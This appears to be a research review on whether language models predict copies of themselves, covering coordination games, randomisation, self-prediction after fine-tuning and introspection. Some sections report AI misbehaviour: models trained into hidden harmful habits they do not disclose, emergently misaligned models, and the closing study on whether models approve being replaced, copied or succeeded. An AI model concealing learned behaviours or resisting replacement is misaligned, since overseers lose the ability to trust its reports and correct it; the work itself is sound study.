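Gemini 3 Pro consistently took the light to mean a cat, so it did well with itself but badly with other models. In one game, it acknowledged that neither meaning had any inherent advantage but used the light anyway, and GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a light naturally meant a dog.

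Most of the models had no such consistent habit. GPT-5.2, as Alice, removed the wall in about 75% of cases before Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical instance of itself, and in only about 5% afterwards. It then turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. A light that is always on carries no information, so a guess by Bob would be worth nothing on average, less than the 0.5 for declining. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 32B, went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog to doing so about half the time. The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies when they had none.

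This result is harder to explain by similarity alone than any in Ballestero's experiment, where the same information slightly improved results. Models seem to assume that a copy will understand them, but they don't check this by working out what the copy would do. Alice and Bob are answering different questions, so having the same weights doesn't guarantee that their answers will fit together. Accurate self-simulation would have helped, because Alice could have imagined seeing the light from Bob's side, noticed that her reading of it varied, and removed the wall.

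The same problem arose when Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs containing a complete strategy for both players. Each program worked well with itself, but two programs by the same model often used incompatible conventions. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which put "off" first, so they paired "cat" with "off".

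*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) points out that these results came from an older generation of models, such as GPT-5.2. But not all newer models do better. In additional tests by Hayler and colleagues, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

### How copies can differ

Copies that need to act differently must either use some difference in their contexts or choose at random. In Ballestero's differing game, the models were much better at reasoning about this than at doing it. They usually reasoned that they should avoid obvious answers, then often settled on the same less obvious one. When asked for a month, they chose September in 30% of cases.

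The models can give more varied answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list 100 valid answers (or all of them, for months and letters) and then choose one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the differing game. Raising the temperature also made copies differ more, but it made them worse at matching, and people were still better at differing even at the highest settings.

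Instructions to be random often fail because a model has nothing random to base its choice on. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) asked four models to choose at random between two equally good options. Their answers either stayed the same or depended on how the options were labelled. In a related test, the models calculated the right probabilities but then always gave the most likely answer. One reply included the explanation that the model had no random number generator.

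Some models instead take randomness from their context. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four copies decide separately whether to take part, aiming for one third to do so. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that took part. Each prompt included a long random identifier that was irrelevant to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its possible range.

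This works well if each copy has its own identifier, which it can use as a private source of randomness. Average losses were then between 0.041 and 0.051, close to the 0.056 expected if each copy took part independently with probability 1/3. When the four copies had the same identifier, all four made the same decision in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, above the 0.111 the group would have lost if no copy had ever taken part. Each copy still took part about as often as it should, so testing a single copy would not have revealed the problem.

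Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem but did not remove it. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous. Private random numbers worked much better. Ezaki and colleagues gave one to each copy of GPT-6 Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna, and in all 768 answers the copy took part exactly when its number was below 1/3.

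Wang offered models a die without telling them when to use it. Each model had one of three roles and six neighbours, and the aim was for no model to share a role with a neighbour. In the key situation, one neighbour had the same role as the model, but switching would create a clash with two or three others. No model switched without the die. When offered it, Claude Opus 5.5 switched after a roll in 21 of 96 trials, GPT-6.2 Astra never did in 496 trials, and the other two models almost never did.

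In a separate set of trials, Wang asked Claude Opus 5.5 for its reasons. In all ten replies in which it switched, it gave the same one: the neighbour with the same role faces the same situation, so the clash will remain if both stay put, and a roll of the die can break the tie. This very simple prediction about another copy requires no knowledge of what the model tends to do, only the assumption that the other copy will do the same. A model can therefore reason about default similarity as well as show it.

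The die also helped on a grid of 81 positions. Claude Opus 5.5 removed every clash in both of its runs, after 22 and 34 rounds, whereas the other models got stuck with 17 to 22 clashes. But neighbours on this grid never moved at the same time, so the die had no ties to break between them. It helped by letting a model accept a temporary extra clash that made a better arrangement possible.

Wang's traffic experiment is closer to the case of two copies acting at once. Copies travelled in opposite directions along three lanes, and two that met head-on could pass only if they moved differently. They usually saw slightly different surroundings, which gave them a chance to choose different moves. Without a die, Claude Opus 5.5 pairs passed on the first attempt about half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra pairs about a fifth of the time. When a blocked copy faced exactly the same situation again, Claude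 changed its move about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. With a die, GPT-6.2 Astra passed as often as Claude.

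## Whether self-prediction survives fine-tuning

Copies of a model behave alike because they have the same weights, and fine-tuning one copy changes its weights. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer conversations then has two related models, the original and the fine-tuned version, which may later have to work together. Fine-tuning also gives researchers a useful test, because it can change how a model behaves without telling the model about the change. In the debate about people, the Huntington's patients came closest to such a test.

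### What each view expects

A hypothetical model accepts a certain risky bet 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on cautious decisions lowers this to 30%, while a copy with the original weights keeps running. Someone then asks the fine-tuned model how often it would accept the bet, and how often the original would.

A simulator runs its current decision process and correctly answers 30% for itself. If it uses the same process for the original copy, it answers 30% again, which is 50 points too low. A model that relies on beliefs it formed before the fine-tuning correctly answers 80% for the original, but it also answers 80% for itself, which is 50 points too high.

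| How the fine-tuned model predicts | About itself (truth: 30%) | About the original (truth: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates both with its present weights | 30% | 30% |
| Uses beliefs from before the fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| Uses a general belief that assistants accept 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Uses beliefs that the fine-tuning has updated | 30% | 80% |

The last row matters because a model may learn from its training examples that it now declines such bets, and still know what it used to do. If it correctly predicts its new behaviour, that is evidence that it isn't relying on outdated beliefs, but it could still be using updated beliefs rather than simulating itself. To tell these two apart, researchers also have to ask it to predict what the original copy would do.

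Default similarity concerns only how often the copies agree. Two original copies agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and two fine-tuned copies 58% (0.3² + 0.7²). An original and a fine-tuned copy agree only 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), which is below the 50% expected if each tossed a fair coin.

### GPT-4o after training on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a model's predictions keep up with a change in its behaviour:

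1. They started with the version of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself.
2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ordinary prompts. None of these examples asked what the model would do.
3. They gave the new GPT-4o other prompts and found those where its answers had changed.
4. They asked it to predict properties of its answers to those prompts, such as the second letter.

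The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 much weaker ones.

GPT-4o had trained on about 30,000 statements about its old behaviour and none about its new behaviour. If it had simply stored those statements as facts about itself, its predictions should have fitted the old answers better. Simulation explains the result more easily, because fine-tuning changed the process the model would run to simulate itself.

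Binder and colleagues asked GPT-4o only about itself, then compared the same predictions with two sets of answers. The 21.7% therefore does not measure how well GPT-4o could predict its original copy, and the experiment does not test the second column of the table above.

GPT-4o's 35.4% accuracy in predicting its new behaviour is also a limited success. It had scored 49.4% on the main tests before this training, but those tests used different prompts, so the difference is only a rough guide to what it lost. When Binder and colleagues trained models on more than 1,000 examples, the models lost their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the loss, but the researchers left these examples out to keep the experiment simple.

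The new answers might also just have been easier to predict. To check this, Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would score equally well on the old and new behaviour. The predictions still fitted the new behaviour better. But training on Claude's answers may have moved GPT-4o closer to what assistants usually say, in which case predictions based on a general belief about assistants would also fit the new answers better. Binder and colleagues argue that a different model would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, but they did not test another model's predictions of the changed model.

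### Training on a moving record

A developer could try to prevent outdated beliefs by training a model on a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using a large set of questions that Anthropic had written with the help of a model. Each question asks about a behaviour or opinion, and the answer that affirms it is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

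They measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". If the rates were 70% and 50%, the gap would be 20 points. They chose this gap because it differs between models, while the plain rate of agreement is similar across them. A model with only general beliefs about assistants should therefore predict the gap badly.

In each training example, the model saw several questions from one category and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to. The correct response was its measured rate, such as 83. The test used 40 categories left out of training.

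But the training also changes how the model answers the questions. Let M₀ be the original model and G(M) the model produced by fine-tuning M₀ on a record of M's behaviour. The first round produces M₁ = G(M₀), which has learned how M₀ behaves but no longer behaves exactly like it. Its developers could instead train M₀ on a record of M₁'s behaviour, but the result, M₂, may behave differently again. A record of M's behaviour accurately describes G(M) only if the two models behave the same, which makes M a fixed point of G.

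An invented rule shows how repeated rounds of training might bring the rate at which a model says it answers "yes" into line with its actual rate. Suppose that training the model to state a rate of r% makes its actual rate (50 + 0.25r)%, and that each round trains it to state the actual rate from the round before. If the original model answers "yes" 80% of the time, the stated and actual rates are 80% and 70% after the first round, 70% and 67.5% after the second, and 67.5% and about 66.9% after the third. They converge at about 66.7%, where r = 50 + 0.25r, because the actual rate changes by only a quarter as much as the stated rate. If the actual rate changed by more than the stated rate, further rounds would widen the gap.

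Blandfort and Pawar report one round of training. The table shows correlations between predicted and measured gaps. Measurement noise limits even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.98. Drift is how far the training moved the gap itself.

| Model | Drift | Before training, with its own behaviour | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
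| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Blandfort and Pawar label the figures in the last column "tuned vs. target" and do not define them precisely. The figures appear to compare the trained model's predictions with its old behaviour, which supplied the training answers. If so, only Qwen's predictions match its old behaviour clearly better than its present behaviour. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so its predictions fit both about equally well.

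Llama's results are harder to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes its behaviour before fine-tuning. Its behaviour did change the most, but its predictions fit the new behaviour much better than the old. Learning to state certain rates may also have pulled its answers towards those rates. If so, its predictions became accurate partly because its behaviour changed to match them. Drift is not the only obstacle, since DeepSeek's behaviour changed the least and its predictions were still the least accurate.

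All four models predicted themselves better after training, so a model can learn about its own tendencies from a record of its behaviour. This is explicit modelling, because the model's beliefs about itself come from the record. If the record is outdated, the beliefs will be too, which seems to have happened with Qwen.

### When behaviour becomes more typical

A fine-tuned model may also get better at describing itself because it has become more like other models. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this using the yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and sexes. They measured how much better each model's self-descriptions fitted its behaviour after training, and did the same for the average behaviour of other models. That average contains no self-knowledge, so any improvement in its fit means that the model has become more typical. Subtracting the second change from the first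 leaves the gain that greater typicality cannot explain:

| Model | Change for self-descriptions | Change for other models' average | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.41 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.14 |

More than half of Llama's improvement disappears. DeepSeek's self-descriptions hardly improved, and most of its remaining gain comes from having become less like other models. Gemma's gain is the clearest case of new knowledge about itself, but it was narrow. On the pushback evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-descriptions and its behaviour fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

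Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, and then made the same calculation. The remaining gain was essentially zero, which shows why the GPT-4o experiment needed a similar control. This result concerns tendencies, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that models can predict short answers.

### Tendencies that no one described to the model

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that showed a behaviour without naming it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes and repeats three of these experiments. In one, a model learns to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. In another, it learns to write code with security flaws. In the third, it plays a game in which it has to get the user to say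 a particular word without using that word itself.

The researchers then ask the model about itself in a new context with no examples of its behaviour, for example whether it prefers risk or safety, or how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. Betley's models often answered correctly. A model that had learned to take risks called itself risk-seeking, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes the statement "The code I write is insecure" from one trained on flawed code.

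These answers count against the view that a model can describe itself only from general or outdated beliefs, since nobody expects an assistant to write insecure code on purpose. But they fit both simulation and updated beliefs. A model could simulate a choice between two lotteries and report that it favours the risky one, or training on many risky choices might have taught it directly that it likes risk.

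Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a network that would produce such self-descriptions. They fine-tuned with adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. The smallest kind of adapter, in a single layer, produced accurate self-descriptions in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The best vectors reached 100% for risk and 87% for code.

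Atticus Wang and colleagues had already shown that a model could learn to take risks through a steering vector alone and still describe the tendency. Lindsey concludes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The vector results suggest that one change can affect both a model's choices and what it says about them, without a separate store of beliefs about itself. But the vector might just bring the idea of risk into whatever the model says on the subject. Asking the model about other models would be a useful check, because it might call every assistant risk-seeking, including the original model without the vector.

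A model's self-description can also change back after further fine-tuning. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. For the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the first stage to 0.43 after the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell further, from 0.62 to 0.14.

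The two scales are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, the smaller models' self-ratings recovered more than their behaviour did, which would not happen if the models were simulating themselves faithfully. The high ratings after the first stage also may not reflect self-knowledge, since a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may call itself evil because that looks like the wrong answer. The models trained on insecure code, which had not learned to answer questions wrongly, rated themselves only 0.36 on average, but their behaviour was also less harmful.

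Many fine-tuned models don't describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave models hidden habits, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. Qwen3 models of three sizes reported their habits less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, note that such models tend to make generic claims about being helpful and harmless instead.

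### Reporting learned decision weights

A model that calls itself risk-seeking needs only one broad fact about itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The character chose the option with the higher score,

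w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the value of an attribute and each w is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. The weights never appeared in the training data, and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers used each model's new choices to work out how heavily it was weighting each attribute. In separate contexts, they asked the model to report those weights. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models before fine-tuning correlated with those actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result.

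They then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These results favour updated beliefs over simulation. To find a weight by simulation, a model would have to imagine many choices and work out how much each attribute had influenced them, all before writing a number. The training seems more likely to have made some information about the weights directly available. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices might instil accurate reports as a side effect, without the model examining its own decisions.

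The results also do not show privileged access. The models were reporting on Macbeth's choices while playing Macbeth, and those choices were in their training data. A different model trained on the same 5,000 choices might report the weights equally well, but Plunkett and colleagues did not test this.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and tested them at different points in training. Qwen3-32B's behaviour changed before its reports accurately described the change. After 1,000 steps, its choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

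If the reports came from running the decision process, they should have improved along with the choices. Gemma-4 31B's reports, however, were accurate and did not lag behind its choices. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices well but never learned to report them accurately, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

### When a simulation uses the old answer

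A simulator can also give outdated predictions. Fine-tuning may change how a model responds to a prompt without changing how it says it would respond to that prompt.

In Binder and colleagues' account, the earlier layers of the network compute an answer and the later layers extract the property being asked about, such as the answer's second letter. Suppose fine-tuning leads a model to complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Etna" instead of "Fuji". If the change is in the early layers, they produce "Etna" in time for the later layers to extract its second letter, and the model correctly predicts "t". If the change is in the last few layers, the earlier ones still produce "Fuji". When the model is given the prompt directly, the last layers turn this into "Etna". But when it is asked for the second letter of its hypothetical answer, the later layers may already have taken "u" from "Fuji".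 The model has then simulated itself using only the part of its decision process that fine-tuning didn't change.

Atkinson and colleagues found evidence consistent with this account. They measured how much each layer's adapter contributed to choices and to reports in 32 pairs of fine-tuned models. In the accurate reporters, both contributions peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, the contribution to reports still peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to choices peaked at layer 49, apparently too late to influence the reports. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, and the model reported its preferences much better than when later layers were trained too.

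Accurate reports and choices also relied on more of the same weights, as one would expect if the model uses its decision process to describe itself. But Atkinson and colleagues studied reports of decision weights, and no one has shown that models err in the same way when asked hypothetical questions about single answers.

The wording of the training examples could cause a similar failure. If every example is a bare prompt followed by an answer, the network may learn a change that applies mainly to bare prompts. A hypothetical question adds other words around the same prompt and asks for a different kind of answer, so the change may not fully carry over. Heavy fine-tuning can also damage the network's ability to answer hypothetical questions, which may be what happened when Binder and colleagues used more than 1,000 examples. Mixing in self-prediction examples seemed to help, which is some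 evidence for this explanation.

An outdated simulation and an outdated belief would both lead the model to say "u", so its answer doesn't reveal which one produced it. Researchers could distinguish them with the test proposed earlier, replacing the network's internal representation of "Fuji", because the replacement should not affect a fact that the model merely recalls about itself.

### Predicting the original copy

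None of these experiments asked a fine-tuned model to predict specific answers the original model would give. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, by training models to say how they differ from the original. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. Most earlier work of this kind had deliberately trained a behaviour into a model and asked the model to name it, but here the changes could be unintended side effects, such as a greater willingness to help with harmful requests after training on ordinary tasks.

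Yoshida and colleagues gave 1,523 test prompts in 13 safety categories to each fine-tuned model and to the same model before fine-tuning, and another model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The difference between the two models' average scores in a category showed whether fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier there. The researchers then trained a single additional adapter to make fine-tuned models report these differences. The adapter also worked to some extent on fine-tuned models and safety categories that were not in its training.

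Their method relies on the fact that a model fine-tuned with an adapter still contains its original weights. The output of each adapted layer is

h = h₀ + Δh,

where h₀ is what the original weights produce from the layer's input and Δh is what the fine-tuning adds. The new adapter worked better on average when it received h₀ and Δh separately than when it had the usual design, which sees only the layer's input. In normal operation, the later layers receive only the sum. The network therefore has no ready way to leave out Δh and calculate what the original would have done, even though all the original weights are still there.

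This doesn't show that a fine-tuned model can predict its original copy without help. The extra adapter learned from many measured comparisons, much as an outside expert might, and it reports broad changes instead of particular answers. A direct test would ask the original and the fine-tuned model to predict both models' answers, on prompts where those answers differ. If they simulate, each should predict its own answers for both models, and so be accurate only about itself. If the fine-tuned model has updated beliefs, it should be accurate about both.

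The original model has a harder task than the fine-tuned one, because its weights contain no information about the later training. In the risky bet example, simulation would lead it to predict that the fine-tuned model accepts 80% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. It could do better only if someone described the fine-tuning to it or showed it some of the fine-tuned model's choices.

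## Predicting a copy that is in a different situation

Even without fine-tuning, copies can behave differently, because the same weights respond differently to different contexts and copies in use rarely have the same context. A predictor therefore has to work out what is in the other copy's context, set aside information that only its own context contains, and judge whether the other copy would respond as the predictor would.

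### One model, two contexts

Copies can diverge even from the same starting prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about uncertain questions, such as whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A copy's reasoning is part of its context, so a predictor that knew only the other copy's original prompt would lack much of the information that shapes its answer.

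The copies still had enough in common that Smolin and Wilder could usually predict one copy's decisions fairly well from the answers of another that had reasoned separately, though the first copy's own answers generally predicted them better.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should start by simulating it with its own thinking process. This method suits copies better than it suits any two people, but the simulation still needs the right inputs.

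### A recall that only one copy knows about

Suppose two copies of a model answer questions for a shop. Copy A has read a notice that the manufacturer has recalled a heater, and copy B has not. A customer asks B whether to buy the heater. Without the notice, this model recommends the heater 90% of the time, and with the notice 5%. Assistants in general, without the notice, recommend it 60% of the time. A has to predict B:

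| How A predicts B | Predicted chance that B recommends the heater | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates B using B's context | 90% | None |
| Simulates B using its own context | 5% | 85 points too low |
| Simulates B, but the notice leaks in 40% of the time | 56% | 34 points too low |
| Uses a general belief about assistants that haven't seen the notice | 60% | 30 points too low |

The third prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%. It is close to the fourth, but the two errors have different causes. Researchers could tell the errors apart by changing what A knows. If A had instead read that the heater won a safety award, and this raised A's own rate of recommending the heater to 99%, the leaky simulation would give about 94%, while the general belief about uninformed assistants would still give 60%.

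Default similarity would produce few matches here, because A and B give the same answer only 14% of the time, compared with 82% for two copies without the notice.

B is in a worse position if it has to predict A, because it lacks an input that A has and may not realise this. If B simulates A using everything it knows, it will predict a 90% chance of a recommendation when the true figure is 5%. It can do better only by considering that A may have learned something B hasn't.

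### Setting knowledge aside

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models a task like A's. The model speaks as a game character who cannot hear or understand something in the model's own context. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who knows no Spanish, what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracts the rate at which replies mention the twin's hidden fact from the rate at which they mention their own scene's.

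For 11 models with downloadable weights, this difference was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked separately, ten of the 11 models correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the speech. The difference was still 68.4 points in the scenes where models answered this correctly, so the ability to identify what a character can't understand is evidently not enough to keep it from influencing what a model writes for that character.

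Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, leaking at most 9 points in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points for foreign speech, but only 3 when it reasoned more. Low leakage could depend on the format of the prompt, however. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description.

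These were fictional characters, not copies, and writing a line of dialogue is different from predicting a choice. Zhang suggests that the models may have learned this from fiction, where authors often translate foreign speech for the reader. Models leaked almost as much when they were asked to write the line in the role of the scene's author. A model asked what its copy will do might not do the same.

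Direct questions about beliefs seem to be easier. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) asked models to estimate where an object's owner would look for it after someone else had moved it while the owner was away. GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the answer that fitted the owner's false belief, with no sign that its own knowledge of the object's location affected the estimate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned less well.

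*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can predict a less informed copy of itself. The model plays an interceptor, who tries to work out four secret words from hints. The researchers prompted the model three times, independently. They first asked it to guess the words. In the second prompt, they revealed the words and asked what it had thought they were before. In the third, they revealed the words and asked what a "second interceptor" would have thought. In the strict version, the model passes only if its answer matches its original guess. The prompt describes the second interceptor as another player, but this scoring treats it as a copy of the model. The leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older models on the benchmark's tests of this kind, though newer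 models have since replaced them.

One remedy, introduced by *Think Twice* (2023), is based directly on simulation theory. The model first identifies what a character knows and then answers from that character's point of view. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a version that keeps the full story in the prompt at the second step, so the model still has to ignore part of it. A similar prompt reduced leakage by 65% on average in Zhang's experiments, but it failed when models included the hidden facts in their lists of what was known.

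Removing the hidden facts from the input worked far better, reducing the average leak from 60.7 points to zero in a second set of scenes. Christian and Mazor's tool relies on the same idea, since a fresh copy cannot be influenced by a fact it hasn't been given. A copy without such a tool has already read the fact and can only try to ignore it.

### Acting on who knows what

A model may correctly describe what another agent knows and still fail to act on it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore tests how models act, using a text game in which the model and a teammate play against two opponents. Objects move between containers while players enter and leave a room. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask a player about a container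 or tell a player what one holds, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing anything. If the teammate has to answer and missed a change to the container, the model should tell them what it holds. If the teammate is up to date, the model should pass.

Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. Each model saw 26 kinds of scenario ten times, and a model that always chose the same plausible action would score 50%. Without written reasoning, older models generally did poorly. The most recent ones matched people at tracking what others knew, but no model did much better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. For example, a model would see an apple go into a box, leave the room while others stayed, and then pass when it should have asked its teammate what was in the box.

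Seven of the more capable models, still without written reasoning, then played a version that replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed:

| What the model has to recognise | Correct actions with the story | Correct actions with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information may be out of date | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate's information is out of date | 89% | 98% |
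| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
| Whether another player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

The rise in the first row shows that the models could usually choose the right action once they had the relevant facts. The difficulty also appeared when Ackerman asked six models direct questions about the stories. They were right 95% of the time about whether the teammate knew a container's contents for certain, but only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves did.

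One weakness of the comparison between self and other is that the story described the missed change only when the teammate was out of date. When the model was out of date, its character was not there to see a change, so the model had to allow for events that nobody had mentioned. The list also reminded the model that things can happen while it is out of the room, which may explain much of the improvement. The gap may therefore partly reflect a general failure to consider unseen events. People, however, did about equally well on all the tasks.

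With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, including the one about themselves. They often restated the events and worked out who had seen what.

The players in the game are other agents in general and aren't identified as copies, but the model that has left the room is in the same position as copy B, which doesn't know that it has missed a notice. These models recognised ignorance in others more reliably than in themselves, which fits poorly with Goldman's version of simulation theory because that version relies on introspection. The results aren't evidence against self-simulation itself, which can work without introspection.

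### Looking for simulation inside the network

None of these results reveals how a model arrives at its answer. Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, looked for signs of simulation inside Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. The model has to say which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. The experiment had four steps:

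1. They rewrote each story with "you" in place of Noor and left out what Noor did not see.
2. They recorded the network's activity for both versions and fitted a linear transformation that turned the activity for Noor's story into the activity for the "you" story. If the model simulates Noor, the first should contain something like the second.
3. While the model was answering about Noor, they altered its activity so that the transformed version moved towards a story in which "you" see the swap.
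4. They measured how often the answer changed to almond milk, then subtracted the rate from a control that used the story in which "you" don't see it.

A result of 1 would fit simulation theory perfectly. The highest values were 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, both at layer 75 of 80. The effect was close to zero in most earlier layers. Each of these two values is the highest from 176 combinations of layer and setting, tested on about 40 stories, so chance may have inflated it.

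Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation may partly explain how these models reason about others, and accept that the models may also use other methods, such as rules of thumb. Even a larger effect would not have shown that the models use simulation. A model that applied a theory to both stories would also need to represent the belief that the milk is almond milk, so pushing its activity towards that belief could change its answer without any simulation. A stronger test would fine-tune a quirk into the model and check whether its predictions about others change too. The experiment also concerned the beliefs of fictional people, so it is not direct evidence of how a model predicts a copy's choices.

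### Whether a copy counts as "me"

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told five models about another deployment that ran as a separate process but had the same weights, memories, context, objective and preferences. They asked the models whether it was "you, or a different individual". The models identified it as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers.

They then fine-tuned each model on 1,200 short dialogues that told it what "I" refers to. In different versions this was its weights, its model family, its goal, its preferences or the particular running instance. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. All but the last of these selves can exist in several places at once. The table shows averages across the five models:

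| What "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves being replaced by an identical copy | Approves being replaced by an unrelated model | Approves the creation of a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | <1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
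| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

A model that identifies with something that can be copied thus becomes more willing to let a copy replace it and, on average, more willing to have copies made. The effect on copying varied widely between models, however. Gemma, for example, approved copying itself 69% of the time before training but at most 12% of the time after learning any of the four plural self-concepts. By contrast, the preference for an identical replacement over an unrelated one grew in all five models under all four self-concepts.

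The training also affected how models said they would set up a successor. Untrained models chose to train it as a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so 43% to 48% of the time, while most of the rest preferred a successor that followed the operator.

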